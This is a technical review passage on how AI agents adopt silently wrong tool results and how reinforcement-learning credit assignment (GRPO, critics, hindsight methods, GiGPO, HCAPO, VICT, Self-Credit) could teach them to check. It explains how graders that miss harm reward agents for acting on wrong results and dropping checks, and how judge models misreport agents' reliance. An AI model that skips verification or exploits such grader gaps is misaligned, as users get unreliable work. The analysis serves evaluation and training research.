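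Late evidence still affected what agents believed at the end of the run. In the suppressed-update test, 26 of the 27 agents that received it late no longer endorsed the false report, while 14 of the 17 that had received it early and adopted the fault anyway still endorsed it. Late evidence had less effect on swapped options, where 20 of 32 agents still endorsed the fault. Changing a belief does not undo an earlier action, so He and colleagues separate preventing an error, revising a belief and repairing the damage.

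### Can automatic judges recover these times?

The labelling software from He and colleagues usually agreed with human reviewers. Three reviewers independently labelled 120 of the runs, and a fourth person settled their disagreements. The software matched the final labels on adoption in 111 runs, and on the order of evidence and use in 66 of the 70 runs where that comparison applied. It works from a precise description of each fault, its counterevidence and what would count as relying on it.

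General-purpose judges did worse. A language model given only the log, the tool descriptions and the task's rules reached an F1 score of 0.64 for detecting adoption. Adding an explanation of how the evidence contradicted the fault raised the score to 0.82. But the agent had adopted the fault in 88 of the 120 runs, so a judge that flagged every run would score about 0.85. Much of the judge's apparent skill therefore came from its tendency to flag runs. With the explanation, it flagged 16 of the 20 non-adopting runs on which it gave a verdict. It detected the fault in these runs but wrongly reported that the agent had relied on it.

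The same judge found the exact step of the first faulty reliance in 49 percent of adopting runs. AgentRx, a program for diagnosing agent failures, found it in 51 percent after He and colleagues adapted it to these faults. AgentRx recognised 93 percent of adoptions when counterevidence came before first use and 90 percent when it came after, but only 9 percent when none appeared. In those last runs the log contains nothing that contradicts the false value, so a judge that looks for contradictions will miss most errors that stay latent to the end. An experimenter who relied on such a judge would wrongly conclude that agents rarely adopt faults they never check.

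### Injecting faults at different stages of a run

An experiment can also vary when in the run a fault occurs, which differs from varying how long it takes before the affected information is needed. In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) dropped messages at different points in runs by small teams of agents. In administrative tasks on a website, they compared losing a tool's reply while the team was still browsing with losing the later message that passed the evidence to another agent. In two of the three team layouts, between 35 and 76 percent of runs survived the first loss, depending on the model, and none survived the second.

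Traces of 110 matched runs with one model explain most of the difference. After the early loss, 74 of the 82 runs that later received another table of data succeeded, and all 28 that didn't failed. After the late loss, no run made another tool call. In the third layout, a second path carried the same evidence to the final decision, and 94 to 100 percent of runs survived the late loss. Runs that go on browsing may succeed for other reasons too, so the comparison after the early loss may overstate the effect of the extra table. Still, losing the later message did so much damage because the team had no other way left to get the information.

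A delay before the agent first uses a wrong value helps only if the agent can get the true value in the meantime. Zhou and colleagues mostly studied missing messages here, which are easier to notice than a wrong stock figure.

### An experiment that varies the delay

None of these experiments varies the number of steps between delivery and first use while keeping everything else fixed, and we know of no published experiment that does. Wang and colleagues propose one, which they call a "dependency-delay intervention". It would vary the number of steps between observing a fact and using it, and test each delay under different policies for summarising the agent's context. They list it among open research priorities and have not run it.

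The step at which a fault is first used equals the step at which it is delivered plus the delay, so an experimenter can't change the delay while holding both steps constant. The experiment therefore has to vary the delay in two ways. Suppose the stock task includes 16 steps of comparing suppliers. In one version, the agent always needs the stock figure at step 21, and the experimenter shortens the delay by moving some of the supplier work before the stock reading. The total work and the length of the context at step 21 stay about the same. In the other version, the agent always reads the stock at step 3, and the manager asks for the order sooner or later. If longer delays have the same effect in both versions, the delay is the likely cause. If they don't, the effect probably comes from how early the reading was or how long the run had lasted.

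The experiment also needs to control the work between the fault and the step where it matters. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) recommends stating a delay in clock time, turns or tokens, and reporting separately how many updates came in between and how far they overlap or conflict with the original information. Sixteen steps of reading other products' stock levels might confuse the agent about the original figure in a way that sixteen steps of reading delivery terms would not. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) separates the number of steps from the amount of text by running the same tasks with ordinary, compressed and padded contexts. In all three, success fell as tasks needed more steps, and compression made the decline steeper. A delay experiment therefore needs clean runs at every delay, since longer tasks will fail more often even when every tool returns correct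 data.

The experiment would first measure the share of runs that check the value before using it, then how often runs adopt the value, how often they fail, and the step at which they detect the fault. Wang and colleagues recommend treating a successful finish as a competing outcome when estimating time to failure. Masked errors should not count as censored for the same reason.

If an agent has a 3 percent chance of reading the stock again at each step, whatever it is doing, it will do so at least once in 17 intervening steps about 40 percent of the time, compared with 3 percent for a single step. Delay would then protect the agent. If it checks only when it is about to spend money, or never, delay will make no difference. The agent's confidence in a figure might also grow as more work depends on it, so that long delays make checks rarer. To tell these possibilities apart by detecting a rise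 in adoption from 50 to 65 percent with the usual 80 percent power, the experiment would need about 170 independent runs at each delay, and more if many runs share the same task.

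## Why does a delayed effect make credit hard to assign in training?

The experiments described so far test agents as they are, and find that they often accept a wrong figure without rereading the source. Developers can try to change that habit with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks, a program scores each attempt, and an algorithm makes the actions in high-scoring attempts more likely. For agents, the score is usually a terminal reward, a single number given at the end of the run, such as 1 for success and 0 for failure. The algorithm then has to divide the credit or blame among all the actions in the run. When a wrong tool result causes harm only late in the run, most of the blame goes to actions that had nothing to do with the error.

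### One score for every token

Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools*, give the standard formulas. Training tries to raise *J*(*θ*), the average reward that a model with parameters *θ* earns over many tasks *x* and many runs *y*. The policy gradient is the direction in which to move the parameters:

∇*J*(*θ*) = E[ Σ<sub>t</sub> ∇ log *π*(*y*<sub>t</sub> | *x*, *y*<sub>1…t−1</sub>) · *A*<sub>t</sub> ].

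Here *π*(…) is the probability the model gives to token *y*<sub>t</sub> after everything before it, and E is the average over tasks and runs. *A*<sub>t</sub> is the advantage, a measure of how much better the outcome was than expected. A positive advantage makes the token more likely in that context, and a negative one makes it less likely.

Many developers use a method called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) to estimate the advantage. The model attempts the same task several times, and run *i* receives

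*A*<sub>i</sub> = (*R*<sub>i</sub> − mean of *R*) / (standard deviation of *R* + *ε*),

where *R* stands for the rewards in the group and *ε* is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Every token in run *i* gets this same number. The full objective, as Dong, Mao and colleagues (2025) set it out in *Agentic Reinforced Policy Optimization*, also limits how far one update can change a token's probability and penalises drift away from a reference model. Neither addition separates a good step from a bad one.

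Giving every step in a run the same reward or penalty is crude, but tolerable when the run is a single long answer to a mathematics problem. Agent runs often have 10 to 100 turns or more. One wrong tool call at turn 3 receives the same penalty as dozens of correct actions after it, as Zhang (2026) points out in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of 69 papers on credit assignment.

### An omission leaves nothing to blame

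In the stock order, even a perfect record of which actions were mistakes would not help assign credit, because the only fault was a missing check, which the agent could have made at any step from 4 to 20.

Zhang distinguishes decision errors, where the agent had enough information and chose badly, from information gaps, where it lacked something it could not get, and adds that most current methods ignore the difference. The stock order fits neither category well, because the agent lacked the true figure but could have got it with one call.

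The policy gradient directly adjusts the tokens the model produced, so it affects an omitted action only indirectly. Suppose, as a simplification, that the model chooses from a fixed list of actions by applying a softmax to their scores. A negative advantage lowers the score of the action taken at step 12 and raises the score of every other action in proportion to its current probability. If rereading the stock had a probability of 1 percent, its score rises only 1/99 as much as it would after an equally large positive advantage in a run where the agent did reread. The model therefore learns about checks almost entirely from runs that contain one.

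Cheng and colleagues show a model that worked through a counting problem without tools, arrived at the impossible value 75.625, and then called Python once, at the very end, to verify the answer. The program repeated the model's flawed assumptions and rounded down without warning, so the model answered 75 instead of the correct 88. A terminal reward of 0 makes this poor check less likely, but it also penalizes everything else in the run and doesn't indicate that an independent check would have worked.

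### The surprise comes at step 30

Some training methods replace the group average with a critic, a second model that estimates the value *V*(*s*) of each situation, meaning the reward to expect from there on. The critic allows a separate judgement of every step through the temporal-difference error,

*δ*<sub>t</sub> = *r*<sub>t</sub> + *γV*(*s*<sub>t+1</sub>) − *V*(*s*<sub>t</sub>),

where *r*<sub>t</sub> is any reward received at step *t* and *γ*, the discount factor, is a number up to 1 that makes later rewards count for less. If a step leaves the agent better off than the critic expected, *δ* is positive.

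Suppose the stock tool returns a wrong figure in one reading out of ten, a second reading is always right, nothing else can go wrong, and *γ* is 1. A well-trained critic will value the situation after step 3 at 0.9. The value stays at 0.9 through the supplier comparisons, the sum and the order, because the agent has seen nothing to distinguish this run from one in which 140 is the true figure. At step 30 the agent looks up the delivery and learns that the warehouse has refused it, and the value drops to 0. The whole negative surprise of −0.9 falls on looking up the delivery, which was a sensible action.

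Training algorithms commonly spread such surprises backwards with generalized advantage estimation, for which Zhang gives the formula

*A*<sub>t</sub> = *δ*<sub>t</sub> + *γλδ*<sub>t+1</sub> + (*γλ*)²*δ*<sub>t+2</sub> + …

The parameter *λ* runs from 0, which uses only the next value estimate, to 1, which uses the actual outcome of the run. The table shows how blame is distributed in the stock order for several values of *γλ*.

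| *γλ* | Step 30: looks up the delivery | Step 21: computes the order | Step 20: last chance to check | Step 4: first chance to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.90 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | −0.90 | −0.35 | −0.31 | −0.06 |
| 0.95 | −0.90 | −0.57 | −0.54 | −0.24 |
| 1 | −0.90 | −0.90 | −0.90 | −0.90 |

With *γλ* at 0, the steps where a check was possible receive no blame. With *γλ* at 1, every step receives the same blame, as in GRPO. Values in between give more blame to later steps. At 0.9, step 4 gets about a fifth of the blame that step 20 gets, although a check at either step would have saved the order.

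A good critic can credit a check as soon as the agent makes it, though it cannot penalize a missing one. If the agent rereads the stock figure at step 12, the expected reward rises from 0.9 to 1, whether or not the second figure matches the first. The check therefore gets a credit of +0.1 immediately, 18 steps before the delivery is due.

A good critic is hard to train because it has to learn the difference between 0.9 and 1 from the final outcomes of many checked and unchecked runs. The delay therefore slows the critic's training instead of the agent's. *GraphHCA* (2026) describes critic training for large language models as costly and unstable when the only reward comes at the end. The evidence is mixed, though. *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) includes results in which a method with a critic solved 54.4 percent of simulated household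 tasks with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, against 72.8 percent for GRPO. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the critic method did slightly better, at 80.4 against 77.6 percent.

### How later mistakes dilute the benefit of a check

A terminal reward also reflects everything that happens after a check, so a good check in a long run often ends in failure for an unrelated reason. A simple model shows how much this matters. Assume that:

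- every run receives the wrong figure, and a run without a check always fails;
- a check always corrects the figure;
- each of the *n* steps after the check ruins the run with probability 0.02, independently of the others.

A checked run then succeeds with probability *p* = 0.98<sup>*n*</sup>, where *n* is the number of remaining steps. This is 0.67 for 20 steps and 0.13 for 100. Unchecked runs never succeed, so the check raises the probability of success by *p*.

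To estimate that benefit, we can take *m* checked runs and count the share that succeed. The standard error of this share is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*m*), so the benefit exceeds its standard error by a factor of

*p* / √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*m*) = √(*mp*/(1 − *p*)).

For this factor to equal a fixed number *z*, we need *m* = *z*²(1 − *p*)/*p* runs. The ratio (1 − *p*)/*p* is 0.50 with 20 steps left and 6.54 with 100, so the longer case needs about 13 times as many rollouts to show the benefit equally clearly. For *z* = 3, that means about 5 checked runs with 20 steps left and 59 with 100. Each longer rollout also has five times as many later steps, so the total number of later steps is about 66 times as high.

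The factor of 13 depends on the assumptions. An observer who already knew that unchecked runs always fail could stop at the first success, and would need 3 checked runs with the shorter delay and 22 with the longer one for a 95 percent chance of seeing a success. If only some runs receive the wrong figure, and we compare equal numbers of checked and unchecked runs, the factor is between about 10 and 13, although both counts go up. If each later step ruins the run with probability 0.002 instead of 0.02, the factor falls to about 5 and both counts become very small. If no later step can ruin the run, the delay adds no noise, since the number of steps matters here only because each one is another chance to fail.

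Real errors are not independent either, and agents repair many of them, as Zhao and colleagues found in coding runs. This makes any general law about length doubtful. In one passage of the survey, Zhang estimates that the signal-to-noise ratio per action is roughly 100 times lower in a 100-turn run than in a single-turn answer, but later states that no multiplier based on length alone holds universally. The later statement fits the calculation above better.

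### Which runs belong in the same group

GRPO scores each run relative to the others in its group, so it matters whether they all faced the same fault. The table shows groups of eight runs on the stock task. It leaves out later mistakes, so a run fails only if it receives the wrong figure and does not check it.

| Group of eight | Faulty reading, checked | Faulty reading, not checked | Correct reading, not checked |
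|---|---|---|---|
| All get the fault, one checks | +2.65 | −0.38 | – |
| Four get the fault, one of them checks | +0.77 | −1.29 | +0.77 |
| All get the fault, none checks | – | 0 | – |
| None gets the fault, none checks | – | – | 0 |

The one run that checks stands out clearly when all eight runs get the same wrong figure. If only four get it, the checking run gets the same score as the four that had a correct reading and never checked, and most of the difference between high and low scores in the group comes from luck. The scores still favor checking, since the seven runs without a check average −0.11, but the signal is weaker and training needs more groups to detect it. In a simulated environment, developers can avoid the problem by deciding which calls will fail before the group starts. Zhang makes a related point that, in comparisons that restart from a saved state, sharing random events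 between branches can change the noise without changing the quantity being measured.

GRPO needs some variation in reward within a group to produce a useful gradient, and a group in which every run fails provides none. All the rewards are 0, so their mean is 0 and every step has an advantage of 0, including the steps where the agent should have checked. *CIGPO* (2026) starts from this limitation and adds rewards to individual turns.

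Dilution makes groups with no successful run more common. If one run in 20 checks the stock and all eight runs in a group get the fault, 76 percent of groups contain no success when 20 steps remain after the check, and 95 percent when 100 steps remain. Groups in which every run succeeds are just as uninformative, so the agent can't learn to check from tasks it always solves without checking.

### Remembering and assigning credit

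Delay creates two problems, which are easy to confuse because both grow with the number of steps. The agent has to remember information over the delay, and the training algorithm has to connect an outcome to an action taken before the delay. Ni, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *When Do Transformers Shine in RL?*, defined a separate length for each problem and built tasks that vary the two lengths independently. They found that transformers, the type of neural network behind today's language models, helped agents remember over long gaps but did not improve long-range credit assignment.

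In the stock order, the agent has to remember the figure for 18 steps, from step 3 to step 21, while credit for a check would have to travel back 10 to 26 steps from the refusal at step 30, depending on when the agent checked. Either length can change without the other. If the agent had computed the order at step 4 and placed it at step 5, and the warehouse had still refused it at step 30, the agent would have had to remember almost nothing, but credit for checking first would still have had to travel 26 steps. If instead a manager asked for the stock level at step 21 and scored the reply immediately, the agent would have to remember the figure for 18 steps, but the credit would not be delayed.

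A large context mostly solves the memory problem for a language model, as long as the harness keeps the old tool results. It doesn't help GRPO assign credit to individual steps, because GRPO uses only the final scores.

### Two earlier answers

RUDDER, which Arjona-Medina and colleagues published in 2019, turns the terminal reward into a series of smaller ones. As Zhang explains, it trains a sequence model to predict the final reward from the steps so far, and the credit for step *t* is the change in that prediction:

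*c*<sub>t</sub> = *R̂*(steps up to *t*) − *R̂*(steps up to *t* − 1).

Several newer methods for language-model agents use the same idea. SPA-RL, for instance, trains a small network to estimate progress and rewards each step for the progress it adds. In the stock order example, the network's estimate changes as the critic's does. It drops at step 30, when the refusal arrives, and rises immediately if the agent rereads the stock at step 12. The network can learn that rise only from enough runs with and without the reread.

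Hindsight credit assignment, which Harutyunyan and colleagues introduced in the same year, works backwards from the outcome. It asks how much more probable an action becomes once we know how the run ended. With a terminal reward, Tan and colleagues write the value of an action as

*Q*(*s*<sub>t</sub>, *a*<sub>t</sub>) = [*h*(*a*<sub>t</sub> | *s*<sub>t</sub>, *s*<sub>final</sub>) / *π*(*a*<sub>t</sub> | *s*<sub>t</sub>)] · *G*,

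where *π* is the ordinary probability of the action, *h* is its probability given the final state, and *G* is the discounted final reward. If successful runs contain an action more often than runs in general do, the ratio exceeds 1 and the action gets extra credit.

If one reading in ten is wrong and the agent checks in five of 100 runs of the stock task, all five succeed, along with about 85 or 86 of the other 95. Checks therefore appear in 5.5 percent of successful runs and 5 percent of all runs, a ratio of about 1.1. The method can credit a check across any delay because it links the action directly to the outcome. The credit is small because a check makes a difference only when the first reading was wrong.

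The obstacle is estimating *h*, which usually takes an auxiliary model or an extra pass through the language model, according to *GraphHCA*. Its method avoids both by deriving the ratio exactly for deterministic tasks with a goal at the end. A tool that occasionally returns stale data makes a task non-deterministic, unless the fault is predetermined.

### Step-level credit for language-model agents

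Recent methods keep GRPO's group comparison and add a second signal for individual steps. GiGPO, from 2025, finds states that occur in several runs of the group and compares the actions the agent took from them. Tan and colleagues' HCAPO applies the hindsight idea with the agent's own language model as judge. *VICT* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) splits the program that scores the run into the separate facts it checks and traces each fact back to the actions that established it.

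All three have results on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, and WebShop, a simulated online shop. The table gives success rates in percent for a model with 1.5 billion parameters.

| Method | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 72.8 | 56.8 |
| GiGPO | 86.7 | 65.0 |
| HCAPO | 87.0 | 68.5 |
| VICT | 91.0 | 81.7 |

Tan and colleagues took the figures for the older methods from earlier papers, and Li and colleagues list the same figures, so the table combines several groups' results rather than reporting one controlled experiment. The advantage over GRPO is large enough to hold up even if the comparison was quite unfair. But Zhang puts runs in these two environments at 5 to 20 turns, and the tests used ordinary tasks without planted tool errors. We therefore have to work out from how these methods calculate credit whether any of them could credit a check whose benefit comes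 much later.

**GiGPO** makes the comparison needed in the stock order example. If several runs have just read 140 and some of them read again while others move on, comparing their results isolates the value of the second reading, however late the outcome arrives. The method needs several runs to reach the same state, which becomes unlikely as histories grow longer and more varied. *When Denser Credit Is Not Enough* (2026) adds that the comparison is unreliable when a state occurs only a few times or the runs split unevenly. GiGPO is also less dependable on open-ended search tasks. *Self-Credit* (Yin, Yin and colleagues, 2026) trained agents on BrowseComp-Plus, a set of questions that take many searches to answer. GiGPO beat GRPO there with a model of 32 billion parameters (38.2 against 33.3 percent) but not with one of 8 billion (26.1 against 27.7 percent). On GAIA, GiGPO scored 13.3 percent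 and GRPO 34.3 percent.

Dong and colleagues' method, ARPO, creates shared states deliberately. It measures the model's uncertainty about its next tokens after each tool result and, when the uncertainty rises enough, starts several continuations from that point. Steps before the split receive the average credit of the branches, and each branch receives its own. This also solves the grouping problem, because all the branches start with the same wrong figure. If one rereads the stock and succeeds, it can be compared fairly with the others. However, uncertainty is a poor sign of silent faults. Dong and colleagues found that it rises after tool results in general, and there is no reason for 140 to raise it more than 410 would. The split may also come too early, since an agent that branches at step 4 might not check until step 12.

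The most direct way to measure the effect of a second reading would be to replay the task from step 12 with and without it. Zhang shows that the average difference in reward is then an unbiased estimate of the action's effect, provided that the restored state is complete and both sets of continuations follow the same rules. It may be impossible to tell from the text log alone even whether the effect was positive or negative, because part of the state is hidden. The dilution calculation applies here too, because many steps remain, so each such measurement could take dozens of continuations.

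**HCAPO** may discourage checking. It puts the successful outcome into the model's prompt, measures how probable each of the agent's actions then is, and divides by the average for the run, which stands in for the ordinary probability *π* because *π* is too hard to compute. A second reading that only confirms the first will probably score low, because the prompt already includes the successful outcome. Tan and colleagues classify actions with a low hindsight score as redundant and present their decline during training as an advantage. On WebShop, the average run fell to about 5.8 steps, compared with 7.8 under GRPO. Many of the steps removed were surely wasted clicks, but some could have been checks, and a count of redundant actions doesn't distinguish the two.

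In successful runs, HCAPO sets negative hindsight signals to zero, so a check that seems pointless only loses its bonus and still keeps the credit that GRPO gives to the whole run. In failed runs, the final reward is 0, so the hindsight value is 0 for every step and can't be used to find where a check was missing.

VICT assigns credit regardless of how much time passes between an action and its effect. An action qualifies for extra credit or blame if it changed a fact that the scoring program checks, revealed evidence for that fact, committed the agent to an answer or broke a rule. If the scoring program for the stock task tests whether the final stock is 500, and its developers have listed the stock reading as evidence, then a second reading that replaces 140 with 410 can earn credit at step 12 for a success confirmed at step 30. A second reading that returns the same figure changes no evidence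 and would probably earn nothing beyond the ordinary group score. In a failed run, the natural target for extra blame is the order at step 22, which wrote the wrong quantity. When the evidence is incomplete, VICT uses the plain GRPO advantage. Li and colleagues describe the link between action and fact as a condition for receiving credit, not as proof that the action caused the outcome.

In **Self-Credit**, Yin and colleagues have the agent identify the important steps itself. Whenever its context grows too long, the agent summarises its history and cites the turns that supplied critical evidence. The researchers then look for similar turns in the group's other runs. A cited turn in a successful run normally gets extra credit. It gets more if it is cited in at least two successful runs and no failed ones, but it gets no extra credit if it is also cited in failed runs. Turns cited in at least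 two failed runs and no successful ones can get a heavier penalty.

On BrowseComp-Plus, this raised the 32-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 33.3 percent under GRPO to 47.0 percent, or about 11 more of the 83 test questions. Runs averaged 39 turns, more than on ALFWorld or WebShop. When components were removed one at a time, the largest drop came from removing the penalty for turns that appear only in failures, which lowered accuracy to 34.9 percent.

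How much credit a check gets depends on how the method matches turns. Yin and colleagues can treat two searches as the same if they return largely the same documents. By that standard, rereading the stock at step 12 would match the original reading at step 3. Successful and failed runs would then both cite "the stock reading", and the check would earn no extra credit. If the method treated the two readings as different, the second would earn a bonus, but the first might be penalised for returning a wrong figure through no fault of the agent. The method also assumes that turns contribute independently to the outcome, which is untrue of a check because it helps only by changing a later action.

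Other methods reward each turn for the information it adds. *A²TGPO* (2026) rewards a turn by how much it raises the probability that the model assigns to the correct answer. *CIGPO* does the same, but takes the probability from a frozen reference model instead of the one in training. If the correct order is 90 units, rereading the stock at step 12 makes "90" much more probable, so that step is rewarded immediately and later mistakes don't reduce the reward.

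The same formula penalises the first reading, because the figure of 140 at step 3 makes "90" less probable, even though the agent was right to read the stock. Averaged over many runs, reading the stock would still earn a positive reward, since most runs return the true figure. A reading that only confirms the first would earn little, because the model already expects the right answer. These rewards also require a known correct answer, which is easy to supply for a factual question but harder for a job like restocking, where several orders might be acceptable.

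## Can an agent learn to check when only the final outcome is rewarded?

Developers usually reward an agent for completing its task but not for the checks it makes along the way. Whether the agent can still learn to check depends on how a wrong tool result affects its score during training. There are three cases.

| Case | What happens in training | What the reward should teach |
|---|---|---|
| Costly faults | Tools sometimes return wrong results, which lower the final reward | To check, if checks save more reward than they cost and the agent sometimes tries one |
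| Unscored faults | Tools sometimes return wrong results, but the grader misses the harm | To act on wrong results, and to drop any check that has a cost |
| Clean tools | Tools always return correct results | Nothing about wrong results, and to drop any check that has a cost |

In the stock task, the run scores 0 if the fault leads the warehouse to refuse the delivery. The fault doesn't affect the score if the agent merely reports the wrong figure and the grader compares only the database before and after the run. If the stock tool never fails in training, a second reading always matches the first.

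An agent with reliable tools still makes mistakes, so it can earn reward by rechecking its own work even when it gains nothing by doubting the tools.

### When does a check pay?

Suppose a sound run earns an average reward of *q*, a share *p* of runs receive a wrong result, and an uncaught wrong result lowers the reward by Δ. An agent that never checks earns *q* − *p*Δ on average. A check costs *c* and catches the fault with probability *d*, so an agent that checks earns *q* − *p*(1 − *d*)Δ − *c*. Subtracting the first from the second gives *pd*Δ − *c*, so a check pays when

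*p* · *d* · Δ > *c*.

If faults don't affect the score, Δ is 0, and if the tools produce no faults, *p* is 0. Either way the left side is 0, so no check that uses any resources is worthwhile.

The fault rate *p* is the chance that the particular result being checked is wrong. If 5 percent of runs contain one wrong reading among 20, and nothing distinguishes it from the others, *p* for any one reading is 0.25 percent. An agent that can spot an odd-looking figure and check only that one gains much more per check, because that figure is more likely to be wrong.

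"Catching" a fault has to include being able to act on it. *Don't Blindly Trust It* (2026), a study of unreliable tool feedback, makes this point about agents that reject suspicious evidence. If the stock tool keeps returning 140 and there is no other source, the best the agent can do may be to report that it can't establish the stock level. Most graders score that report 0, the same as a wrong order, so Δ is 0 and the agent learns nothing from being careful.

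The cost *c* can be hard to see because an outcome-only reward often doesn't penalize tokens or steps. A check still has a cost if it uses up the step limit. Some developers add an explicit penalty. In *Bench2Robust*, Chen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) took 2 percent off the reward of a completed run for every turn beyond the twelfth. They also halved the reward if the agent made the same call three times and removed it entirely at four, which stops agents from repeating themselves but also limits how often they can reread a source.

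Checks can also do harm by leading the agent to reject a correct result, which *When Tools Lie* measures as "false distrust". If a check wrongly rejects a correct result with probability *f*, at a loss of *L*, the condition becomes *pd*Δ > *c* + (1 − *p*)*fL*. If *p* is 0.05, *c* is 0, the check always catches the fault, and Δ and *L* are both 0.7, checking does more harm than good once the agent wrongly rejects more than about 5 percent of correct results.

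### How many runs does it take to see the benefit?

Checking may raise the average reward and still be hard to learn, because the benefit is small compared with the ordinary variation between runs. Suppose the agent checks in 10 percent of its runs, and the check carries no penalty and always catches the fault. A run without the fault succeeds 70 percent of the time, and an uncaught fault always causes failure. Checked runs then succeed 70 percent of the time and unchecked runs succeed with probability *s* = 0.7(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability of a fault, so checking raises the success rate by 0.7*p*.

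The standard error of the measured difference over *N* runs is √([0.21/0.1 + *s*(1 − *s*)/0.9]/*N*). For the benefit to equal two standard errors,

*N* = 4 · [0.21/0.1 + *s*(1 − *s*)/0.9] / (0.7*p*)².

| Fault rate *p* | Success with a check | Success without | Runs needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 70% | 66.5% | About 7,700 |
| 0.10 | 70% | 63% | About 1,900 |
| 0.50 | 70% | 35% | About 77 |

The bracketed term stays near 2.35 at all three rates because most of the noise comes from the few checked runs, whose success rate doesn't depend on *p*. Detecting the benefit therefore takes about 19/*p*² runs, so if faults are ten times as rare, it takes about a hundred times as many runs.

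Even a small penalty of 0.02 per check lowers the net benefit at *p* = 0.05 from 0.035 to 0.015 and sharply raises the number of runs needed, to about 42,000. Chen, Nguyen and colleagues' training settings allow for at most about 45,000 runs (937 tasks, 16 runs each, three passes).

These figures are only a rough guide to training. The algorithm makes a small adjustment after every batch, whether or not the result is statistically significant. A benefit of half a standard error still pushes in the right direction more often than not. But that push competes with random pushes on every other habit, and the agent's behaviour changes while the small adjustments add up.

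An analyst who knew which runs had received the fault could compare checked and unchecked runs among those alone, and would need far fewer runs. The same formula gives about 340 runs in total at *p* = 0.05, though it is crude with so few checks among them. The total would grow as 1/*p* instead of 1/*p*². GRPO isn't given this information, so groups without a fault add only noise.

### An agent that never checks

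The example assumed that the agent already checks in one run out of ten. Suppose instead that it checks with probability *π* and otherwise moves on. The expected push that training gives to the score for checking is *π*(1 − *π*) times the benefit of a check. This is 0.09 times the benefit at *π* = 0.1, about 90 times smaller at *π* = 0.001, and zero at *π* = 0, however valuable a check would be. With a free check and *p* = 0.05, detecting the benefit at two standard errors would take about 690,000 runs if the agent checked in one run out of a thousand.

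Some current agents are close to that limit in some settings. DeepSeek V4 Pro didn't reread the booking in any of its 30 runs in He and colleagues' suppressed-update test. Chen, Nguyen and colleagues met the same problem when training recovery from tool failures. They report that their untrained model's runs rarely contained enough successful recovery to provide a useful signal, so they described the recovery options in the prompt during training. When they tried plain GRPO without that prompt, success under faults was 23.0 percent, compared with 23.2 percent for the untrained model. The two training recipes differ in other ways too, but the result is consistent with the argument about exploration.

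### Training with more faults than the agent will meet

Since faults are rare in most real systems, a developer might raise the fault rate in training to make the benefit of checking visible. In the example, raising the rate from 5 to 50 percent cuts the number of runs needed to detect the benefit from 7,700 to 77. But the agent then learns how much checking is worth when half of all runs contain a wrong result.

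If each check reduces the reward by 0.02, checking raises the average reward only when the fault rate is above about 2.9 percent. At a fault rate of 50 percent, checking adds a net 0.33 per run, so training will teach the agent to check nearly always. If the agent then works where one run in a thousand contains a wrong result, each check adds 0.0007 on average and subtracts 0.02. The agent loses more reward when it wrongly distrusts a correct result, and almost every result it doubts is now correct. Mixing clean and faulty runs in training lowers the average fault rate but helps the agent adapt only if something visible distinguishes the two, such as an odd value or a tool that has already failed once.

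High fault rates can also remove the successes that training depends on. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (2026) reports an experiment in which tools randomly returned an error message while a 3-billion-parameter model was being trained. Test performance held steady up to a failure rate of 5 percent per call and fell clearly at 10 percent. At 10 percent, about 65 percent of ten-call runs would contain at least one error. The paper attributes the drop to having too few successful runs to provide a reliable reward signal.

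Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026) saw a stronger version of this in *Learning to Act under Noise*. After training with disturbances in every run, their 8-billion-parameter model completed 14.75 percent of food-delivery tasks without faults, compared with 21.25 percent after training with no disturbances. Disturbing at most half of the runs, and increasing the difficulty only as the model adapted, raised the figure to 22.25 percent.

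### Rechecking one's own reasoning

The best-known evidence that outcome rewards can teach checking comes from DeepSeek-R1 (2025), a reasoning model by the Chinese company DeepSeek. *Understanding Aha Moments* (2025) recounts that the developers used a rule-based reward and saw the model begin to reflect on its answers and correct itself, in an "anthropomorphic tone". The developers rewarded correct answers, not reflection.

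Several groups then tried to reproduce the effect. *SRPO* (2025) reports that self-reflection, correction and backtracking became more frequent during training, and that the model sometimes wrote code to verify its solutions to math problems. However, the paper measured frequency by counting words, including "but" and "maybe" as well as "recheck" and "double check", so the increase may partly reflect longer or more hesitant answers.

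Papers disagree about whether training created the habit of checking or strengthened one that was already there. *Understanding Aha Moments* cites a replication that found self-reflection at epoch 0, before any training. *Logic-RL* (2025) found reflection and verification by the tenth training step, and both then grew steadily, without a sudden jump. *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) reports that self-validation sometimes exists in the base model, and that reinforcement learning strengthens it only under strict conditions, such as starting from a strong base model.

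The formula above would predict this strengthening, since a habit has to occur before a reward can act on it. The other conditions also favoured rechecking. A model working on hard mathematics problems makes many mistakes, so *p* is high, and a wrong answer loses the whole reward. A recheck adds some text to the same answer and needs no tool. None of this holds for an agent that receives one wrong stock figure in a thousand.

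More talk of rechecking also does not mean that the model has become better at finding mistakes. *To Mix or To Merge* (2026) measured that ability separately. It fine-tuned a base model with 4 billion parameters on 14 million examples, then used GRPO to train five specialists, each on one kind of task, and one model on a mixture of all five. Each model then judged whether its own answers were correct, once from the final answer alone and once from the full reasoning. The table gives the average judging scores over four benchmarks.

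| Model | Judging the final answer | Judging the reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 71.8 | 83.3 |
| Mathematics | 76.8 | 77.0 |
| Coding | 73.9 | 77.5 |
| Science | 75.4 | 83.2 |
| Instruction following | 77.4 | 79.0 |
| Tool use | 77.1 | 91.1 |
| All five mixed | 73.9 | 58.1 |

Every trained model got better at judging from the final answer, but only the tool-use model got better at judging from the reasoning. Better task performance correlated with better judging of answers (0.63) and worse judging of reasoning (−0.53). Neither correlation is firm with so few models. If each of the nine models in the paper's full comparison counts as one point, a correlation has to reach about 0.67 to be statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level.

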